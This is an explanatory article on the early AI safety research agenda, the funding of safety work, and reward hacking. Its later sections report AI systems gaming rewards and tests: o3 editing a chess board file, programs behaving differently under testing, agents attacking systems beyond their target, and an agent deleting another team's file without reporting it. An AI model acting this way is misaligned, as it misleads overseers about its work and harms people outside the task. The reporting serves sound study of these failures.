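In reward hacking, the agent finds an easy way to score well that defeats the purpose of the task. A robot that loses reward for every mess it sees can shut off its camera, and one that earns reward for every mess it cleans can make more messes. If a designer notices that cleaner offices use more bleach and rewards the robot for using bleach, the robot can pour it down the drain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The agent might also tamper with the device that computes the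 reward. If a person supplies the reward, the agent has a reason to coerce that person.

Amodei and colleagues argued that these failures have general causes beyond careless design, such as sensors that show only part of the world, and so may have general remedies. Most of the remedies they suggested were partial. Capping the reward stops an agent from gambling on an enormous payoff, but the robot with its camera off still earns the full reward. Developers could also plant a "trip wire", a loophole that a well-designed agent would leave alone, and watch whether the agent exploits it.

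"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed an experiment using a "delusion box", a device from earlier theoretical work that lets an agent distort its own observations. The paper called for simulations in which the opportunity to do this arises naturally, for instance because the agent can alter the light that reaches its camera. The experiment would test whether the agent kept acting on the world when distorting its observations was easier.

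### An objective too expensive to check: scalable oversight

The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones. It could get this right by asking everyone in the office about every object, but that would make it impractical. It has to use a few answers to predict what people would say about the rest.

Amodei and colleagues framed this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward in only a small share of episodes but is scored on all of them. The agent can learn to use signals that are easier to observe and that predict the true reward. Suppose the true reward comes from a person's detailed inspection of the office. The robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result fairly well, and later that visible dirt predicts the answer. Sweeping a mess under the rug would break the link between these signals and the inspection,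 so a robot that still faced occasional inspections would have a reason not to do it.

Concrete Problems in AI Safety suggested testing whether an agent could learn when it saw its reward only some of the time. The first tests would use simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and show the agent its reward in a random 10% of episodes. If it learned nearly as fast as usual, the next test would use Atari games, where the agent might ask how many points it had earned when a particular enemy ship was destroyed. After that, people could supply the rewards for a harder task directly. OpenAI and DeepMind tried something close to this with human judgments in 2017.

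### The right objective, learned badly: exploration and unfamiliar conditions

A robot that is trying out ways to mop should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Amodei and colleagues called this problem, safe exploration, "arguably the most studied" of the five and mainly summarised existing methods. Designers had often handled it by programming an override, such as making a helicopter climb when it gets too close to the ground. This works if they can list the dangers beforehand. Amodei and colleagues asked for a set of test worlds with many different traps, both physical and abstract, and one agent that could learn to avoid them all. Safety Gym, which Amodei helped to write three years later, met part of this request, but its dangers were all physical.

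The last problem is distributional shift. A robot trained on factory floors may use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash an office pet with soap. A good system would perform well in most new conditions and detect when it was performing badly. One standard method gives more weight to the training examples that resemble the new conditions. If accented speakers made up 10% of the training recordings but make up 50% of users, the method gives each of their recordings five times its original weight. This fails when the training data contain hardly any such speakers. It also works only if the same input still has the same correct answer. Nobody can check that without labelled data from the new setting, so the system can fail without anyone noticing.

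"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and testing it on noisy and accented speech. The recogniser could make mistakes as long as its confidence matched its accuracy, so that when it was 70% sure, it was right about 70% of the time.

### Why the authors thought the problems were becoming urgent

Amodei and colleagues named three trends that made safety more pressing. Reinforcement learning, in which a system constantly interacts with its environment, was becoming more useful. Agents and environments were becoming more complex, which gave agents more things to break and more loopholes to find. Systems were also becoming more autonomous. A speech recogniser can do only limited harm by returning the wrong words, but a system running an industrial plant may do damage before anyone can correct it.

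The paper's case was mostly about the future. Olah (2016) called the five problems "minor issues today" in Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* likewise acknowledged that companies could usually fix a badly designed advertising system after losing a little revenue. But game-playing agents were already exploiting glitches to win, and OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) reported that developers were building some of the problems into OpenAI Gym, its free software for testing learning agents.

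### Setting superintelligence aside

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as an example of the extreme scenarios that dominated public discussion, and wrote that such scenarios were unnecessary and could lead to imprecise speculation. They listed the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community" and described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own and little concerned with modern machine learning. Yet they expected their own experiments to be "robustly useful" against both short-term and long-term risks.

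Amodei told his interviewer that these positions were compatible. He thought Bostrom's scenarios described the five problems in a system more powerful than people, and he called his disagreement with those who worried about such scenarios "tactical". He wanted to guess how a system might fail, test the guess and try again, because science had made a lot of progress that way.

MIRI said the two agendas differed in where to begin. Its own older agenda started with the least understood long-term problems, because they would probably need the most work and were most likely to change how researchers saw everything else. Amodei and colleagues started with the long-term problems that applied best to existing systems, which were the easiest to connect with other researchers' work. The two groups drew opposite lessons from the evolved circuit that became a radio. MIRI cited it as a reason to distrust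 testing, while Amodei and colleagues cited it as an example of reward hacking, which they wanted to reproduce in the laboratory.

The experiments proposed in Concrete Problems in AI Safety can help explain reward hacking in strong agents if it resembles reward hacking in weak ones, but in some cases it may not. Amodei and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise a trip wire, avoid it and do less obvious harm elsewhere. This is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, and none of their proposed experiments involved an agent that could tell when people were watching. Results from weak agents were more likely to apply to strong ones for distributional shift and side effects, since a stronger agent can still meet unfamiliar conditions or break things its reward function ignores.

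### How people received it

Amodei said the response was more positive than he had expected. Oren Etzioni had co-written the 1994 paper on planners that refuse orders and was now a prominent sceptic about long-term AI risk. Amodei recalled him saying, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought that such sceptics had mainly objected to vagueness, and that the paper gave them problems they could write papers about. The press also liked the modest tone. The website Robohub ran the headline *Forget Doomsday AI—Google Is Worried about Housekeeping Bots Gone Bad* (Perlongo, 2016).

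People who did worry about advanced AI were also pleased. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called the paper a milestone, and MIRI's newsletter, on the Future of Life Institute's website, called it "very promising". Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project, which funded such research, recommended it in a post of the same title. Karnofsky (2016) disclosed that four of the six authors were friends and technical advisers of his organisation, so his praise was not independent. That autumn a White House report on AI discussed the five problems, according to MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

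### Old problems, a hard case and bad intentions

Few of the problems on the list were new. Olah wrote in the announcement that machine-learning researchers had already thought quite a bit about most of them, and the paper cites earlier work on every one. Economists had known Goodhart's law for decades, and Stuart Armstrong had written about low-impact agents in 2012. Side effects and reward hacking had mostly been topics for theory or informal discussion, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* added proposals for producing both in a simulator.

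The paper is more open to the complaint that it avoided the hardest case. In its second agenda, published a month later, MIRI matched its own topics with the paper's. One MIRI topic with no counterpart was how to build systems that lack default incentives to deceive their operators or compete for resources. The paper mentions shutdown and agents that coerce people for reward only in passing.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* leaves out deliberate misuse because it covers accidents, and an attack by someone who controls an AI is not an accident. It lists "abuse" as a related topic that deserves research, along with privacy, fairness and security. The omission is reasonable for one paper, but it matters more if readers mistake a list of accidents for a list of everything that can go wrong.

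Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared the original paper's list of problems with real failures and found it too narrow even to cover accidents. One of their cases was an Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 while the operator was distracted by a phone. The software had failed to identify a person crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did, and US investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have overridden the system but relied on it too much to be ready to do so.

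Raji and Dobbe concluded that researchers should study engineering practice and the people a system affects, and should stop assuming that designers mean well. A company may knowingly sell a product that harms others. Their cases show that a technical safeguard does little good if nobody uses it, but not that the technical problems were the wrong ones, because a car that recognised the pedestrian, or detected its own uncertainty, might have stopped.

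### Later agendas

Five years after the original list, Schulman and Steinhardt helped revise it in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). The paper grouped the problems under four headings: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety (the safety of the institutions and computer systems around the AI).

| Problem in 2016 | Place in the 2021 agenda |
|---|---|
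| Side effects | Alignment, as unintended consequences |
| Reward hacking | Alignment, as "proxy gaming" |
| Scalable oversight | Partly under alignment, as checking claims that people cannot verify quickly |
| Safe exploration | No section of its own |
| Distributional shift | Robustness, with the detection of unusual inputs under monitoring |

Much of the new material was about monitoring. In 2016, Concrete Problems described a designer who knows what a robot can do but worries about how it will do it. By 2021, developers were training large language models whose abilities surprised them. GPT-3, for example, had learned arithmetic without being specifically trained to do it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore wanted tests for dangerous abilities and for backdoors, which are hidden faults that an attacker plants during training and can trigger later. They also added malicious use, cyberattacks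 and deception as problems. They wrote that an advanced agent might deceive people without malice, because deception helped it win approval.

They too wrote for sceptical readers. Hendrycks later explained that the paper was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. In the Alignment Newsletter, he said he wanted more than a third of machine-learning researchers to work on safety. So the published agenda does not include everything its authors feared.

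Some writers have since used the word "accident" more narrowly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates accidents, such as a failure caused by one mistyped character, from misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developers' intentions. Amodei and colleagues had put both in one category, which made little practical difference when no system understood what its developers wanted.

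The problems are also no longer minor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, reports that AI safety incidents now affect millions of users. Researchers met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on the new priorities, and they wanted to attract enough public and private money for safety research to keep pace with AI's capabilities.

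## How were machine-learning researchers drawn into safety work?

In 2014 hardly anyone who built learning systems was studying how advanced AI might go wrong. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute did almost all the safety research that year, on a combined budget of $1.75 million, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Over the next five years a few donors and organisers tried to interest other machine-learning researchers in safety. Many of those they approached thought the subject was science fiction, or at least that it was far too early to study it.

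### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng gave the best-known version of this objection. He had taught AI at Stanford and worked on it at Google, and by 2015 he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview that February, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he saw no realistic path from the software he and his colleagues were writing to a machine that turned evil. He thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms. Translation programs, for example, had been trained on far more Chinese and English than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had read a fraction of it. Evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he did not know how to work on it productively. He compared it to overpopulation on Mars, where crowding and pollution may one day kill many settlers but nobody can do anything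 useful about it now. He worried more about machines taking people's jobs. A year later he told a conference that he did not mind others starting committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one, as Fortune (2016) reported.

Russell answered Ng in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. Russell also thought the Mars comparison was misleading because it suggests a journey nobody is planning, while companies were already spending huge sums to make AI more capable. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

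This answers Ng's point about distance well, but it is a weaker answer to his other point, that he could not see what to work on. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, while in 2015 nobody knew how advanced AI would be built. The best reply to this second point was a list of experiments a machine-learning researcher could run, which Amodei and colleagues published in 2016. Ng's "hundreds of years" now looks much too long, given the theorems AI systems had proved by late 2026.

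Oren Etzioni based a similar argument on a survey in which most experts put superintelligence more than 25 years away. He called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that even Bostrom and Russell did not really see a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review, that being more than 25 years away does not make a catastrophe safe to ignore.

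Reputation mattered too, because a young researcher who believed that no serious colleague worried about AI had a good reason to keep quiet. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander listed established scientists who took the risk seriously. One was David McAllester, whose work had influenced the chess computer Deep Blue and who thought machines would inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves.

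### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit then run entirely by volunteers, set out to make such views respectable. From 2 to 5 January 2015 it brought leading AI researchers to San Juan, Puerto Rico, to meet economists, lawyers and ethicists. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers kept journalists out and let nobody share a speaker's remarks without permission, so that people could talk frankly.

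An open letter followed, calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The signatories included DeepMind's three founders, Peter Norvig of Google, and Tom Dietterich, president of the main association of AI researchers. By the time Amodei and colleagues cited the letter in 2016, it had 8,600 signatures.

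The letter was about how society could gain the benefits of AI while avoiding the pitfalls. Almost anyone could agree with that goal, so a signature is weak evidence that the signer feared superintelligence. But the mild wording helped researchers, who could now cite a document signed by the leaders of the field when a colleague or a funding agency asked whether safety was a real subject.

### Musk's $10 million

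Elon Musk attended the conference, and on 15 January he gave FLI $10 million for research grants, most of it for technical work, according to CSER (2015). He said he gave the money because leading AI researchers had called safety important.

FLI chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants. Kumar (2015) put the awards at about $7 million in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, though FLI later gave the total as $6.5 million. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a research centre on AI strategy. Others went to well-known academics who had not been part of the safety community. Dietterich, for instance, proposed to study how an AI system can act cautiously when it encounters something its designers never anticipated.

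Some of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a funder created by the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. It added $1,186,000 after deciding that Musk's share would not cover all the good proposals. Deep learning, where methods were advancing fastest, was under-represented among the winners of this first big recruitment drive, as Open Philanthropy noted in its account of the grant. FLI had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out. Many of the funded projects received about $60,000 a year, less than the cost of one graduate student. AI Impacts estimated that a safety researcher at a company cost about $300,000 a year, including computing.

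After a year and a half, Open Philanthropy reviewed the results. FLI reported 43 peer-reviewed papers, and its grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked good enough for Open Philanthropy to consider funding them directly. Eight grants had gone to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. These people would probably have done similar work anyway. The reviewers had also become more worried that some applicants were describing their existing research as safety research to get the money.

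### From a grant to the 2016 agenda

Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023) records an award of $50,000 to Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley. He wanted to study AI systems that do what a human operator would have told them to do, without asking each time. Such a system may predict the operator's wishes wrongly, and the operator may not understand the task well enough to give good instructions.

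*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* covers much the same problems under the name "scalable oversight". Christiano co-wrote the paper during the grant. According to its acknowledgements, the FLI programme supported him, and he did a smaller part of his work as a contractor and at OpenAI.

The grant paid for only part of the agenda, since four of the six authors worked at Google or OpenAI. But two others also had links to the FLI programme. Jacob Steinhardt received $88,050 for a summer school. Dario Amodei sat on the review panel as Open Philanthropy's adviser and argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten of these advanced and four won grants. The money therefore helped a small group of people who already knew one another to work on safety, rather than converting sceptics.

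Christiano later became a funder himself. In *Funding for alignment research*, Christiano (2017) offered about $120,000 for independent work, enough to pay one person $10,000 a month for a year.

### A university centre, conferences and careers

Short grants could not train many students. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under Russell, according to the centre's announcement (2016). Open Philanthropy (2016) estimated a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's technical advisers. The grant covered only about $1.1 million a year, so the centre would have to raise money elsewhere to spend $2 million. In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with nearly $12 million over five more years,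 according to Good Ventures (2021).

FLI held its second large conference in January 2017 at Asilomar in California. The participants adopted 23 principles for AI, each supported by at least 90% of them. One principle is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Hassabis and Musk both signed the list, which was not binding.

Organisers also held workshops at conferences that machine-learning researchers already attended. Steinhardt ran one on reliable machine learning at the International Conference on Machine Learning in June 2016, with support from the FLI grants. By May 2019 another leading conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, had a workshop on safe machine learning. Doctoral students could use these workshops to present safety research to potential employers.

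Open Philanthropy began to support doctoral students in AI directly in 2018, when it chose seven for its first class of fellows. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do a lot of good, told readers with technical skills to consider safety research. It interviewed Amodei for its podcast in 2017 and the next year published a guide for engineers who wanted to move into the field. Readers could follow its advice without a doctorate, which opened the work to programmers whom academic grants would not have reached.

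### How many people worked on technical safety?

Probably only a few dozen people worked full-time on AI safety in 2015. One researcher who counted them in 2025 first estimated about 50, then accepted that this was too high after someone active in the field recalled at most 30.

According to AI Impacts, at the end of 2016 MIRI had seven research fellows and DeepMind had three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just arrived. OpenAI and Google Brain probably had about one each. This total of fewer than 15 people at the four best-known groups excludes academics with FLI grants. The figures for companies came from conversations and hiring gossip.

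The estimate for 2019 is much rougher. The researcher who counted in 2025 looked at the staff pages and publications of about 70 organisations and guessed how many people at each worked on technical safety. The total was about 600, growing by 21% a year, which implies about 190 in 2019. But the method assumes that each organisation has always been its present size, so it overstates the numbers for the early years. It can also miss people at universities. A member of the Berkeley centre complained that a similar count left out many of the centre's researchers.

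Even the 2025 figure is small compared with the AI industry, though it may soon be out of date. Organisers of research fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete their programmes in 2026.

### What recruitment achieved

AI Impacts estimated that spending on AI safety nearly quadrupled between 2014 and 2016, to about $6.6 million. This increase somewhat overstates the growth in research, because several key people moved from nonprofits to DeepMind and OpenAI, where their salaries were much higher.

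The recruiters were responsible for some of the growth, because they funded people, meetings and a university centre that would otherwise have had trouble finding money. An official at the US National Science Foundation also contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell then argued for adding language like FLI's to one of the foundation's calls for proposals. It is harder to tell how many researchers the recruiters persuaded. Many machine-learning researchers in the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues wanted AI safety to have more priority, but nobody had asked them the same question before the letter, and AlphaGo had just given them another reason to think about advanced AI.

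### Did recruitment also speed up AI?

Some critics think the effort made the danger worse by giving talented staff and a good reputation to companies that were racing to build AI. The early recruiters did not see themselves as opposing faster AI development. Jaan Tallinn, who helped found FLI and had invested in DeepMind, compared building advanced AI to launching a rocket, where the first challenge is to accelerate as much as possible and the next is to steer. Open Philanthropy's list of reservations about the 2015 grants included useless research and counterproductive regulation, but not the chance that the grants would speed up AI.

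The careers of the people involved are some evidence for the critics' view. Musk funded FLI's grants and co-founded OpenAI in the same year. Amodei advised on the grants, joined OpenAI and in 2021 co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. Christiano helped OpenAI and DeepMind develop a method for training systems on human preferences. This kind of safety research makes a product easier to sell as well as safer, and companies later used the method to turn language models into popular chatbots.

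In defence of the recruiters, little money was involved. AI Impacts forecast that the whole AI safety field would spend $10.5 million in 2017, a small fraction of DeepMind's wage bill that year. Google had bought DeepMind before the Puerto Rico conference and would have kept building AI without any safety researchers. If companies were going to build AI anyway, it was better for them to employ people who understood the risks.

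That defence is weaker for OpenAI, which still depended on donations in 2017. Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million that year, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. The grant was roughly a fifth of all the donations the nonprofit ever received. It helped keep a second major laboratory in the race and gave OpenAI the approval of the best-known funder of safety research. In return, Open Philanthropy could hope for influence, since its head, Holden Karnofsky, sat on OpenAI's board.

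Karnofsky may have had little influence over OpenAI. Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI, wrote that Altman had told her Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan for a for-profit company. According to Zilis, Altman said Karnofsky might have given more if OpenAI had stayed a nonprofit, and mentioned $100 million. OpenAI went ahead with the for-profit company in 2019.

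## How do agents earn reward without doing what was intended?

In December 2016, six months after Amodei and colleagues had illustrated reward hacking with an imaginary cleaning robot, OpenAI published a real case. Its researchers had trained an RL agent on CoastRunners, a motorboat racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well.

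The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its average score was still 20% higher than that of human players, according to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

The learning procedure raised the score, as it was supposed to. The same score had worked well enough for human players because they already wanted to win the race.

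### Why a good measure fails under strong optimisation

The score in CoastRunners was a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. A proxy can match the goal closely across ordinary behaviour and still fail once an agent searches hard for the proxy's highest value.

In an invented boat race that lasts 100 seconds, 20 targets worth 10 points each are spaced evenly along the course. A boat that covers half the course scores 100, and one that finishes scores 200. Among boats that drive forwards, the score measures progress perfectly. But a lagoon near the start has three more targets, which reappear every 12 seconds. A boat that reaches it in four seconds can circle eight times in the remaining 96 and score 240 without going any further along the course.

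Suppose that one attempt in a thousand finds the lagoon and all the others drive forwards. A designer who watches ten attempts and keeps the best has a 99% chance of getting a boat that races, and so will probably see nothing wrong with the scoring rule. If a computer runs 5,000 attempts under the same rule, there is a 99% chance that the best one is a boat that circles.

Goodhart's law began as a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about British monetary policy. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguished four ways a measure can fail once it becomes a target.

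In the regressional variant, the proxy is the goal plus some luck, so choosing the highest scorers also selects for luck. If skill and luck contribute equally to the spread of scores, a driver who scores 20 points above the mean is, on average, only 10 points better than the mean driver. In the extremal variant, the relationship between the proxy and the goal holds in the normal range but fails at the extremes, as it did in the lagoon. In the causal variant, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Fast boats throw up a lot of spray, for instance, but an agent rewarded for spray might learn to splash without going faster. The adversarial variant involves someone else with different aims. If a buyer chooses boats by their results on a published test course, the builders have a reason to design for that course.

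The remedies differ too. Averaging more races reduces the effect of luck, but no number of ordinary races would reveal the lagoon.

For one kind of flawed reward there is a mathematical fix. DeepMind (2020) described the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, a payment for steps along the way that makes a long task easier to learn. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it rode in circles. A year later Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who would disagree about the dangers of AI long afterwards, proved with Daishi Harada that extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged if they have this form:

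extra reward = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Here Φ is any number the designer attaches to each state, such as the metres of course completed, and γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. If γ is 1, a boat earns 50 points for advancing 50 metres and loses them for going back, so returning to the same point earns nothing overall. The formula keeps badly chosen hints from changing the final goal, but it does not help if the designer has described that goal wrongly.

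OpenAI suggested other remedies, including imitating human players and asking people to judge the agent's behaviour. An agent might also learn from many racing games that finishing usually matters. But OpenAI warned that an agent trained on games where driving off the road carries only a small penalty might also treat it as minor where it was dangerous.

### Bicycles, aeroplanes and digital organisms

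By 2018 people were collecting such stories. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, combined lists by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others into one, which she introduced in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. Specification gaming is another name for reward hacking. She put the entries in a common format, kept clear hacks but not merely poor solutions, and invited readers to submit more examples through an online form. By 2020 the list had about 60 entries.

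*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic and colleagues, is another large collection from the same year. It covers evolutionary search, in which a computer randomly varies a design, keeps the versions that score best and repeats the process. Dozens of researchers contributed stories from their own laboratories. Many of these stories had previously circulated only in conversation, because researchers treated such results as faults to fix before they could run the experiment properly.

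The cases have different causes. In some, the reward accurately measures the wrong thing. DeepMind researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. Picking up the block and placing it was difficult. The arm instead flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward.

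In other cases the reward is reasonable but the simulator is faulty. In the late 1990s Robert Feldt used evolutionary search to design a controller that would brake landing aircraft gently. Some of the controllers got perfect scores by applying forces that would have broken up a real aircraft. The numbers were too large for the program to store, so it recorded the forces as zero and scored the landings as the gentlest possible. Fixing the simulator would prevent this failure without changing the objective.

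A third group of failures comes from how the result is checked. Charles Ofria wanted to stop small self-copying computer programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he ran the program in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The programs still got faster, because evolution had favoured those that stopped copying themselves when they received the test inputs. When Ofria then made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, programs evolved that sped up only some of the time, and some passed the test by chance.

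Deleting the programs that failed the test was enough to leave the ones that behaved differently when measured. No one had designed them to deceive, and they had no concept of a test. People can be misled in a similar way. In 2017, a simulated robot hand trained on human judgments learned to hover between a ball and the camera, so that it seemed to be holding the ball.

One case in the evolution collection closely resembles what coding agents do today. An automatic software repair system had to fix a program that sorted lists, and it made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another task, a test compared the program's output with the right answer in a file. The system produced a program that deleted the file and returned nothing, and the test counted this as a match.

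The failure occurred in both evolutionary search and RL, with tiny programs and with deep networks, over more than twenty years, so it is not specific to one algorithm. But these collections cannot show how common it is, because nobody recorded how many experiments went as planned. People were also more likely to submit a funny failure than a dull one, which makes gaming look more frequent than it was. Subtle exploits that nobody noticed are missing from the lists, which has the opposite effect.

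### Does capability make it worse?

To measure the effect of capability, researchers had to create flawed rewards on purpose. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt built nine for four simulated tasks: directing traffic, choosing policies in an epidemic, controlling a diabetic patient's blood sugar and playing an Atari game. Each task had a "true" reward, which the agent never saw during training. Pan and colleagues then varied the size of the network, the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

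More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars where a slip road joined a motorway. It was meant to keep everyone's journey short, but its reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks let the cars merge, while larger ones stopped cars on the slip road so that traffic on the motorway could keep moving fast. This raised the average speed because the many fast cars outweighed the few stationary ones.

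Sometimes the true reward held up as the agents became more capable, then dropped sharply once they were capable enough to find a different strategy. Such drops make it harder to predict a large model's behaviour by testing smaller ones. However, Pan and colleagues chose rewards they expected to fail, so their results show what effect capability can have when a reward is flawed but give little evidence of how often rewards are flawed.

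### Rates among language-model agents

Since late 2024, the most prominent cases have come from language models that write out their reasoning and use tools, for example to edit files and run programs. Developers train these models partly by RL, often rewarding them for passing automatic tests. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) argues that specification gaming limits how far RL can teach skills that people cannot easily verify.

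A language model may exploit a task the first time it sees it, without the trial and error the boat needed to find its lagoon. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) made text versions of a set of simple test worlds that DeepMind had built in 2017. Without any training in those worlds, the models earned a high visible reward while doing worse on a hidden safety objective.

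Palisade Research, a nonprofit, told models to win a chess game against Stockfish, which they could not beat by normal play. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and that an earlier model, o1-preview, tried to in 36% of 123 runs. Because the models had no honest way to win, these figures measure what they do under strong temptation. In a more ordinary test, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks lasting eight hours or more, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026). Even at that rate, simply counting successes overestimates what the models can do.

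The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system without breaking the rules of the exercise. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems that were not the target. In one test that staff had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's infrastructure and set off a security alert. When asked afterwards, the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time, so asking them was not a reliable check.

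AISI found no clear tendency for stronger models to cheat more or less. It compared finished products that companies had trained in different ways, whereas Pan and colleagues kept the flawed reward fixed and varied the agent's capability, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. AISI concluded that training methods, including training meant to prevent cheating, matter a great deal.

Results that the security start-up Gray Swan began publishing in December 2026 show large differences between companies. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished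 without reporting this.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

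The order near the top means little, because the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between 4% and 50% is too wide to be due to chance. Newer models from Anthropic and Google did better than some of their older models, which fits AISI's view that training matters. Gray Swan pays for these public tests, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its definition of cheating is broader than specification gaming, since it includes crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected.

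How often a model cheats can also depend on its surroundings. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. Testing agents alone may badly underestimate how often they will cheat in a team.

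Human inspectors and AI judges also miss some cheats, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) planted loopholes in a standard set of coding tasks so that a program could detect when an agent used one. This makes the count reliable for the planted loopholes, but an agent may still find others.

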